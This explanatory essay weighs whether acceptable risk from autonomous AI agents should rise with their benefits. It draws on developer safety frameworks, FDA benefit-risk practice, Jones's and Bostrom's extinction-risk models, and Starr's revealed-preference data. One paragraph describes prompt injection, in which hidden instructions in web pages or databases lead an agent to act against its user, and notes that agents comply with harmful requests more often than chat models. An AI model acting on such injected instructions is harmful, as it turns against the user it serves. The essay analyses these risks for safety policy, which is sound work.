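# Should the acceptable risk from autonomous AI agents rise with the benefits they deliver?

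## What acceptable risk means, and which benefits are set against it

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, company or regulator allows for the sake of some activity. Aviation authorities set it for aircraft, and nuclear regulators set it for power stations. The question of how much risk to accept now also arises for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions (running code, sending messages, moving money) with little human approval of each step. Somebody has to decide when an agent may go into use, and with what safeguards. A deployment threshold is the condition on risk or capability that determines this decision.

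One position is that acceptable risk should rise with benefit, much as people accept road deaths because they want cars. A second is that benefit should count only between two fixed limits, so that risks below the lower limit need no justification and risks above the upper limit cannot be justified. A third is that certain limits should hold whatever the benefit. A fourth is that an agent should be judged against what it replaces, or against what rival developers have already released.

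### Why an agent's risk is harder to fix than a machine's

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, break an agent into four parts. A large language model does the reasoning, tools let it act on files and websites, instructions set its role, and a memory carries information from one step to the next. They list actions such a system can take on its own, including executing code, processing payments, altering databases and publishing official statements to customers, courts or the press. They expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation has applied several controls.

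Engineers can state a risk limit per flight-hour because an aircraft has one job, and one hour of flying is much like another. The American rule allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts that limit to one per 114,155 plane-years. An agent has no comparable unit, because the same model may spend one hour summarising meeting minutes and the next changing the settings on a company's servers. A failure rate averaged over both tasks would not describe the risk of either.

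Agents that share a base model or a set of tools may also fail together by making the same mistake, whereas worn aircraft parts mostly fail one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, raises this possibility but says evidence of it in deployed systems is still limited. It also warns that with agents, people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage.

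Agents also face attackers, who adapt. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and the agent reads them and acts on them against its user's wishes. Developers find this hard to defend against because they don't control the content. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, cites a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Unlike a valve, an agent may fail more often once attackers learn where it is weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are in a chat window, so testing the underlying model as a chatbot is no substitute for testing the agent.

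An agent's benefits and harms come from the same permissions. An agent that can only draft payments is safe but slow. If it can also send them, it saves the finance department hours of work, but a payment on a forged invoice that would have stayed a draft now goes out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly points out that oversight can be costly and can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth having. Benefit and risk therefore tend to rise together, often from a single change of settings, so a rule that lets acceptable risk rise with benefit allows the most risk from the agents with the widest powers.

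### Terms for the harm

Safety engineers describe a risk by its severity and its probability, and often multiply the two to get an expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death a year both come to one expected death a year, but most people do not regard them as the same risk. To distinguish such cases, engineers also refer to individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies or suffers serious harm, and societal risk, the yearly chance of a single event that harms many people at once.

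Suppose ten million people rely on copies of an agent, and each person faces a one-in-ten-million chance per year of dying through its mistakes. If the copies fail independently, about one person dies each year. If they all fail together, there is a one-in-ten-million chance each year that all ten million people die, and otherwise no one does. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, so only a measure of societal risk shows the added danger of copies failing together.

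Inherent risk is the level of risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rivals' models. A marginal risk figure is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose very different ones.

Loosely, an "acceptable" risk is any risk that a decision-maker permits. Strictly, it is a risk small enough to ignore. Specialists who use the strict sense call a risk "tolerable" when people put up with it for a benefit but expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it. The argument over benefits is almost entirely about tolerable risk, because a risk small enough to ignore needs no benefit to justify it.

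Comparing deaths with money also requires a value of preventing a fatality, which is the most a public body would spend to avert one statistical death. If this value is $10 million, a measure that lowers the yearly chance of death by one in 100,000 for each of a million people averts ten statistical deaths a year, so the body would spend up to $100 million a year on it. The value applies to small changes in risk spread over many people and doesn't put a price on any identified person's life. It is much harder to interpret when the chance of death is large or the victims are known.

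### Four things called benefit

Much of the dispute over benefit and risk comes from shifting between different meanings of "benefit". The broadest meaning is the value of everything the agent does for everyone, compared with a world without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risk, uses the word this way. It requires the company to publish reports explaining its reasoning on whether the risks of its models are justified by "their corresponding benefits to the world". A written judgment of this kind is a risk-benefit determination.

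The money saved by omitting one more safeguard is much smaller than the total benefit of AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it wrote that the safeguards it had activated in May 2025 had come at a reasonable cost to its operations, but that this might not be true of stricter ones. That statement concerns the cost of safeguards, not the value of the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gives a reason to keep the two separate. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as though the probability of disaster were fixed, because developers' choices change it. If developers can lower the risk, the total benefit of AI cannot determine how far they should lower it.

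"Benefit" can also mean the good lost by delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause gives up the good the models would have done in that time. Most of their total value still arrives later, but some losses are permanent, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment.

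The last benefit is the developer's revenue, which is an unreliable guide to the others. Customers may gain far more than they pay, and the price leaves out harm to people who never bought the product. Risk bearing capacity, an established technique described by Ziosi and colleagues, specifies how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. By that standard, a richer company may take more risk, regardless of who could be harmed.

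A hypothetical case shows how much the four can differ. An agent is worth a total of $1 billion a year to everyone it affects, including $200 million to its developer. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, which a monitoring system costing $5 million a year would reduce to $20 million.

- On the value of the whole activity, the agent passes easily without the monitor, since $1 billion exceeds $100 million.
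- On the money saved, leaving the monitor out is indefensible: it saves $5 million and costs $80 million in extra harm.
- If fitting the monitor means releasing three months late, the delay forfeits $225 million of net good (a quarter of $900 million). The monitor then gains $75 million a year, so the wait pays for itself after three years of operation.
- On revenue, the developer sees $50 million of lost sales and a $5 million yearly bill, set against a reduction in harm that mostly benefits other people.

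The $1 billion does not show that the monitor is unnecessary, which is a separate question. The inference is tempting in practice because people who deploy agents are under pressure to economise on safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limits on permissions and access among the measures likely to suffer when they are costly or slow to develop.

### Five candidate rules

The positions are easier to compare as functions. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of an agent and *L* the highest yearly risk at which it may be released, with risk measured as expected harm. *R₀* is the risk of whatever serves as the baseline. The letters *k*, *a*, *c*, *C* and *m* stand for numbers that somebody has to choose.

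| Rule | Limit | If *B* grows tenfold | Position it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | *L = c* | No change | Some limits hold whatever the benefit |
| Proportional | *L = kB* | Tenfold | Acceptable risk rises with benefit |
| Power | *L = kBᵃ* | A thousandfold if *a* = 3, about threefold if *a* = ½ | Acceptable risk rises with benefit |
| Capped | *L* = the smaller of *kB* and *C* | Tenfold at most, and never above *C* | Benefit counts only between fixed limits |
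| Baseline | *L = R₀ + m* | No change unless the baseline moves | Judge the agent against what it replaces or what rivals release |

The proportional, power and capped rules are all benefit-scaled limits, meaning they may rise with the benefit. The proportional rule follows from cost-benefit reasoning. If a public body values preventing one statistical death at $10 million, an agent worth $1 billion a year breaks even at 100 expected deaths a year, and *k* is one divided by the value of preventing a fatality. The power rule comes from attempts to infer from people's behavior what risks they accept, a method known as revealed preference. If its exponent is above one, the tolerated harm grows faster than the benefit.

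In its full form, the capped rule has a floor as well as a ceiling. Risks below the floor need no justification, risks above the ceiling are unacceptable whatever the benefit, and benefit matters in between. The best-known example is the British tolerability-of-risk framework, which includes a duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Supporters of a capped rule and supporters of a constant limit can therefore agree on the ceiling. They disagree about risks below it, where the capped rule still allows more risk from a more useful agent.

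Under the baseline rule, the limit *L* does not depend on *B*, but it can still change. If *R₀* is the risk from a rival's newest agent, *L* rises whenever the rival releases a more dangerous one.

None of these formulas specifies which kind of benefit *B* measures. If *B* is the developer's revenue, a proportional rule permits more risk as sales grow, which is a different policy from permitting more risk as the benefit to everyone grows.

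### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Each rule needs a stated level of risk, and most AI developers do not state one. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Such a threshold describes what a model could do, but the likelihood and severity of harm also depend on the number of capable attackers and on defences elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds often leave these factors out.

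*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. None of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some specified severity but not probability, which leaves the limit incomplete. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Campos and colleagues give an example of a limit that includes both, which is no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They propose that regulators set the figure through a democratic process.

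Developers prefer to rely on capabilities because they can test a model before release, but have little or no history from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The tests have been less decisive than developers hoped. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. That same month, in the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such judgments were becoming harder to make with confidence and were more subjective than it would like.

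A capability threshold still implies a risk limit, even if nobody writes the limit down. Campos and colleagues describe tolerated risk, capability level and safeguard strength as linked, so that fixing any two determines the third. Suppose an agent at a given capability level would enable ten large frauds a year without safeguards, and the required safeguard stops nine of them. Whoever approves release on those terms has accepted one large fraud a year. Because nobody has written that figure down, outsiders cannot tell which of the five rules produced it, or whether it rose when the next model was expected to bring larger benefits.

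## The welfare argument for accepting more risk when more is gained

Refusing to release a useful agent can lead to deaths, just as releasing a dangerous one can. Suppose an agent that checks hospital prescriptions prevents 200 deaths a year and causes 10 through bad advice, while an agent that writes advertising prevents none and causes four. A constant limit of five deaths a year would block the prescription checker, resulting in a net 190 more deaths a year, and allow the advertising agent. Defenders of a benefit-scaled limit think both decisions are wrong. They argue that safety rules exist to leave people better off, and that nobody can check whether a rule does so without looking at the benefits.

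They add that the two kinds of mistake get unequal attention. Newspapers can name the people killed by a drug that a regulator approved, but when a regulator rejects a drug that would have worked, patients die of their illness and hardly anyone connects the deaths with the decision. A commentator at FEE, an American free-market organisation, called these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Fear of blame may well make a regulator too cautious, but it has less effect on an AI developer, who loses revenue by holding an agent back.

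### The net-benefit test

Economists put the argument into practice through risk-cost-benefit analysis. In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) explains that the analyst lists every risk, cost and benefit of a proposed action, converts them all into money, and adds them up to see whether the benefits exceed the risks and costs. Her example is a waxy, carcinogenic coating that makes vegetables keep longer. The analyst weighs the reduced spoilage against the extra cancers among workers and the cost of labour and materials.

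Under the proportional rule, the prescription checker passes easily because, at $10 million per statistical death, it does $100 million of harm a year and $2 billion of good. The advertising agent does $40 million of harm and passes only if its benefits are worth more than that. Analysts add up gains and losses across everyone affected, so an agent can pass even if the losers are never compensated.

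Critics object that some values cannot be priced and that nobody knows the probabilities of rare accidents. Shrader-Frechette replies that faults in a method are no reason to drop it unless somebody has a better one, since officials with limited money must still choose which lives to save. She thinks analysts can repair many of the faults, for example by giving extra weight to risks that fall unfairly, or by commissioning rival analyses from groups with different ethical assumptions. Her reply works well against critics who would rely on intuition, but is less effective against supporters of a constant limit, who offer another method. She also says she knows of no economist who would make the test the sole basis for a decision, so other limits could apply alongside it.

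The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), British guidance for government departments, endorses "taking a good risk in pursuit of benefit" but doesn't specify how much risk a given benefit justifies. Staff score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, multiply the two scores, and compare the result with the department's risk appetite. The score doesn't include benefit, so departments can only allow for it when they set their risk appetite, which the guidance describes as the most challenging part to define.

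### How medicines regulators apply it

Medicine has openly traded risk against benefit for longer than any other field. All drugs can have adverse effects, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), greater risk may be acceptable when patients have no other treatment. The agency is likely to tolerate less risk when many safer treatments exist, or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent disease.

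The Code of Federal Regulations' *Drugs Intended to Treat Life-threatening and Severely-debilitating Illnesses* (1988) justifies accepting more risk on the grounds that doctors and patients will generally accept worse side effects from a drug for a grave illness. The rules allow more residual risk for these drugs but still hold companies to the ordinary safeguards, including informed consent, ethics-board review and the reporting of adverse reactions.

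A risk limit that depends on the benefit can also be stricter than a uniform one. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for different diseases, given the harm of rejecting an effective drug. The best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

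Surveys of patients show similar trade-offs. In *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A* (2023), patients would accept an extra 4.6% risk of developing inhibitors (antibodies that stop the treatment working) to go from twelve bleeds a year to none, and half that risk, 2.3%, to go from twelve to six. The bladder cancer patients in *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer* (2025) would accept a 40% risk of serious side effects for one more disease-free year and 72% for two, which is somewhat less than proportional. Both surveys asked about hypothetical choices.

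Such figures are easy to misuse when one treatment carries several risks. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* (2025), a survey of people with the blood cancer myeloma, those willing to trade would accept either up to an 8% chance of death from treatment or a 30% chance of going to hospital with a severe reaction, but not both, for two more relapse-free years. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that maximums worked out one at a time mislead decision-makers, because patients must take the risks together. Developers of agents could make the same mistake if they set separate limits for fraud and data leaks and justify each by the agent's whole benefit, which counts that benefit twice.

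The medical comparison has two weaknesses. First, a patient who takes a risky drug is also the person it may cure, whereas an agent's user may expose strangers to harm. The FDA does consider risks to other people in some cases, such as misuse of opioids and accidental exposure to them. Second, the FDA requires substantial evidence that a drug works before weighing its benefits against its risks, and a developer's forecast of an agent's benefits to the world is much weaker evidence than a clinical trial.

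### The largest risk worth taking

A short derivation shows how far acceptable risk should rise. Let *c* be a person's yearly consumption, with today's level set at 1, and let *U(c)* be the value of a year lived at consumption *c*. Death has a value of zero. Suppose the person can accept a permanent rise in consumption from *c₀* to *c₁* that carries a one-off chance *p* of immediate death.

Declining the offer gives *U(c₀)* for every remaining year. Accepting gives *U(c₁)* with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise nothing. The number of remaining years is the same either way, so it cancels, and the offer is worth taking as long as (1 − *p*)*U(c₁)* is at least *U(c₀)*. The largest acceptable chance of death is therefore:

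*p\** = 1 − *U(c₀)*/*U(c₁)*

We can get numbers by setting *U*(1) = 6, a figure from the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Valuing the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million implies about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Two possible utility functions both give *U*(1) = 6. Under log utility, *U* = 6 + ln *c*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Under *U* = 7 − 1/*c*, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and total utility never reaches 7.

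| Consumption rises | Largest acceptable risk, *U* = 6 + ln *c* | Largest acceptable risk, *U* = 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| By 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| A thousandfold | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Without limit | Approaches 100% | Never passes 14.3% |

Acceptable risk rises with benefit in both columns, but it approaches 100% only in the log column. In the other column, unlimited wealth can raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, so a person who accepted more than a one-in-seven chance of death would stand to lose more than they could gain. Acceptable risk can therefore rise with benefit and still have an upper limit, even if nobody sets one.

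For small gains the two functions agree almost exactly, and acceptable risk is close to proportional to benefit. The choice between them hardly matters for an agent that makes people 1% richer but matters a great deal for systems that might transform the economy. Neither function supports a limit that grows faster than benefit, which is the relationship the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred from people's behaviour.

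### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones applied this reasoning to AI as a whole. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, so running the AI becomes less attractive. The best policy is to run it until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk.

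With a risk of 1% a year, that ratio is 10, and the value of life starts at 6. Under log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under *U* = 7 − 1/*c*, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all under either function. The answer therefore depends heavily on the risk figure, and Jones describes both figures as "completely made up".

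Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He uses a net discount rate of 1%, which gives later years slightly less weight. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. Utility is logarithmic when γ = 1 and equals 7 − 1/*c* when γ = 2. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adoption is worthwhile.

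| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the 14.3% in the earlier calculation. The figure is lower because people would have grown richer without AI, so AI accounts for only part of the gain. The same correction applies to an agent if its users would soon have had another way to do the work.

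Longer life changes the results far more than extra wealth does. If the value of each year stays constant, the value of a whole life is that amount divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes life worth a third more. By the formula for *p\**, that would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became richer. Apart from discounting, each added year is worth as much as the last, while added consumption is worth less and less. On this reasoning, we should tolerate much more risk from an agent that speeds up cures than from one that makes goods cheaper. But Jones assumes the fall in mortality and does not estimate how likely it is, so a developer could not cite his 29% without first showing that its agents will save lives on that scale.

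A high cutoff also doesn't justify leaving the risk high. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million value of life to argue for heavy spending on safety. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US output per head ($85,000). He finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even after allowing for the possibility that much of the money would achieve little and giving no weight to future generations.

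### The cost of delay

Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes the harm such a delay might cause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. Only the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented count as harm from a delay. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

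Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. The formula for *p\**, with years of life in place of utility, then gives 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, as the largest acceptable chance that everyone dies. If AI added only 20 years, the largest acceptable chance would be 33%.

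The 97% figure assumes there is no third option. In his next model, people can wait while safety work reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling. This gives the following limits.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is no higher than |
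|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |

The benefit is the same in every row, but the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 3.4%. If the risk starts at 20%, it is best to wait about eight months when the risk falls by 10% a year, and about two and a half years when it halves each year.

His later models add discounting, better quality of life and a preference for a secure short life over a gamble on a very long one. Most of the recommended waits are still under ten years. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis doesn't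 by itself support any particular policy. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he posted a correction because an error in his code had hidden cases where some pause was optimal.

### Disputes within the approach

The largest numbers depend mostly on the choice of utility function, and no one has evidence about how people would value a thousandfold rise in consumption. Jones prefers γ above 1, partly because under log utility society would accept any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. But the bounded function, *U* = 7 − 1/*c*, falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, so taken literally it implies that living on less is worse than death. It is reasonable only near the incomes for which Jones calibrated it. The 14.3% ceiling is best read as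 showing that a ceiling can exist, not as an estimate of its level.

Bostrom's calculation considers only people now alive. Including future generations makes delay less harmful relative to extinction, because the deaths that occur during a delay do not end humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the continuing risk that something else destroys civilisation. It concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Suppose, for illustration, that other causes bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If *m₀* is set to that figure, the background risk ends at launch and AI risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of just under 1% instead of 19%.

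One defence, from the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that existing people's interests are one part of a fuller ethics and are worth studying separately. Jones's results also complicate the objection. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers his cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people live longer too and, with a fixed birth rate, there are more of them.

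Both authors treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. By that logic, the 97% cutoff would also permit a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept such a launch. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two risks differently and that accounting for their view could make the cutoffs more cautious.

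Irreversibility also counts against a simple net-benefit test. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is sound and would deliver $10 billion in benefits over its lifetime, and a 50% chance that it is faulty and would do $8 billion of damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $1 billion, so it passes the test. A year of trials would show whether the agent is sound, but would lose $1 billion of the benefits if it is. Waiting has an expected value of $4.5 billion, because nobody would release a faulty agent.

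Defenders of early release reply that deaths during a delay are irreversible too. That is a good reason to count those deaths against waiting, but the trials' findings would still be valuable. However, being able to withdraw an agent can make immediate release the better choice. If operators could shut down the faulty version after $0.5 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth $4.75 billion, slightly more than waiting.

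## What people's choices show about the risk they accept

The patients in the surveys above said how much risk they would take but didn't have to take it. Drivers, smokers and coal miners take real risks for things they want, and accident records show how large those risks are. In 1969 Chauncey Starr applied the revealed-preference method to such records to look for a general rule linking the risk people accept to the benefit they get.

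### Starr's calculation

Starr wanted a standard for national decisions about large technologies. He reasoned that society arrives at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial and error, so old statistics should show that balance. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions he needed, that accident records contain consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction.

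He measured risk as a person's chance of death per hour of exposure. Suppose a million people each spend 100 hours a year on a sport, and 100 of them die doing it. That is 100 deaths in 100 million hours, or one in a million per hour. An hourly rate lets us compare the risk of a sport people play for an afternoon with the risk of electricity, which they live with all year.

He measured benefit in dollars. For activities people choose, he used the amount a typical participant spends on them. For activities people have little choice about, he used the amount they contribute to a person's income. He put the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 per person per year, almost a quarter of American output per head, because he thought output might fall by that much without it.

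Starr plotted risk against benefit and found that accident rates in mining rose with roughly the third power of the wage. A similar curve seemed to fit a range of everyday activities. The curve for voluntary activities was about 1,000 times higher than the curve for involuntary ones, and he concluded that the public will accept that much more risk when it is voluntary. He also noticed that as more people used cars and planes, the risk fell and levelled off near the risk of dying from disease. He suggested that people use the risk from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

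Under the cubic rule, an agent that delivers ten times the benefit of another could acceptably pose a thousand times the risk. But if it exposed people who had not chosen to use it, the factor for involuntary risk would cancel the entire increase.

### Refitting the same data

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. Starr's mining curve treated a miner's whole wage as the reward for taking the risk, although a miner would earn most of that wage even in a perfectly safe pit. When they subtracted pay for the basic job, which they estimated at about $2.00 an hour in 1967, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk.

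If risk is proportional to the pay above a basic wage, plotting it against the total wage can make it appear to rise with the cube of that wage. In a hypothetical example, one mine pays $2.70 an hour and another pays $3.40, both including a basic wage of $2.00. The extra pay is $0.70 and $1.40, so the second mine is twice as dangerous. But its total wage is only 26% higher, and 1.26 cubed is about 2.

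Even the corrected figures probably overstate what employers paid for danger. In handbooks on setting wages, job hazards accounted for at most 10% of pay, and large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, although the small ones had more accidents. Connolly and Mazur added data from other kinds of mining and from several states in a 1971 study that Otway and Cohen cite. They concluded that the figures didn't justify inferring any relationship between pay and danger.

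For everyday activities, Otway and Cohen fitted separate curves to Starr's voluntary and involuntary points.

| Data | Exponent | Accepted risk if benefit doubles | Accepted risk if benefit rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's published rule | 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Mining, after subtracting basic pay | About 1 | Twice | 10 times |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times | 63 times |
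| Involuntary activities | About 6 | 64 times | A million times |

The last two rows would mean that people's tolerance for risk rises fastest with benefit where they have the least say. That is hard to believe, and it rests on very little data. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted their curve to the other three.

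With so few points, the location of each one matters a lot. Starr put the benefit of electricity at $1,000 per person by estimating the output that depends on it. Otway and Cohen showed that the electricity industry's own output, even with gas and sanitary services included, was only about $100 per person. They didn't claim that either number was correct, but under a cubic rule, a tenfold difference in the benefit makes a thousandfold difference in the permitted risk.

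The factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks is also doubtful, because the gap between two curves with different exponents depends on the size of the benefit. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, each doubling of benefit narrows the gap about eighteenfold, until the curves cross. The comparison with disease is doubtful too, because many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car. Over the period Starr plotted, car travel grew about sevenfold and disposable incomes grew about fourfold.

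Starr attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen worried mainly about readers who treated those results as laws of behaviour. They accepted that people weigh perceived benefits against perceived costs, but doubted that a simple formula describes how. Of the refitted results, the one for miners, in which accepted risk rises roughly in proportion to benefit, comes closest to the welfare argument, which predicts near-proportionality for small gains. Neither the miners' result nor the welfare argument gives a regulator a good reason to let an agent's risk limit grow with the cube of its benefit.

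### Asking people directly

Starr's method assumes that people find existing risks acceptable. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands.

Some participants rated only the benefit of each item to society, and others rated only its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice the benefit or risk of the lowest item. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers divided perceived risk by that factor to get an acceptable level. If participants gave an item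 a perceived risk of 60 and said it should be three times safer, its acceptable risk was 20.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with almost the same questions about the same 30 items. They recruited Americans online in 2013 and kept the answers of 75 people. The table compares the results of the two studies.

| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that the risk was too high | 50% | 25.8% |
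| Judgments that it was acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Judgments that it could be higher | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit, participants who rated risks | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| The same, participants who rated benefits | 0.31 | −0.12 |

The 1978 results support a benefit-scaled limit in one respect, because participants would allow somewhat more risk for more benefit. The link was weak, with benefit accounting for 18% of the variation in acceptable risk in one group and 10% in the other (the squared correlations). The same results count against Starr's evidence, since participants judged existing risks too high in half of cases, and the current level of risk they perceived had no clear relationship with benefit.

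In 2013, participants found two-thirds of current risks acceptable, which is closer to what Starr assumed, but acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber think many of the risks have actually fallen since the 1970s, noting that smoking rates nearly halved and firearm deaths fell from a peak of 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. They add that the League's members may have held stricter standards than most people.

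Neither survey can settle whether acceptable risk rises with benefit. Both samples were small. With only 30 activities, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level (two-sided), so the 1978 correlation of 0.31 is not significant either.

Some of the 2013 answers suggest that participants were not trading benefit against risk. They rated handguns the riskiest item and below average in benefit, yet on average wanted almost no reduction in the risk. They rated police work among the more beneficial items but wanted it at least 12 times safer. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if more safety would not be worth restricting or changing the activity. Someone who opposes gun control could therefore call the risk from handguns acceptable while seeing little benefit in them. And people who value the police may want officers to face less danger.

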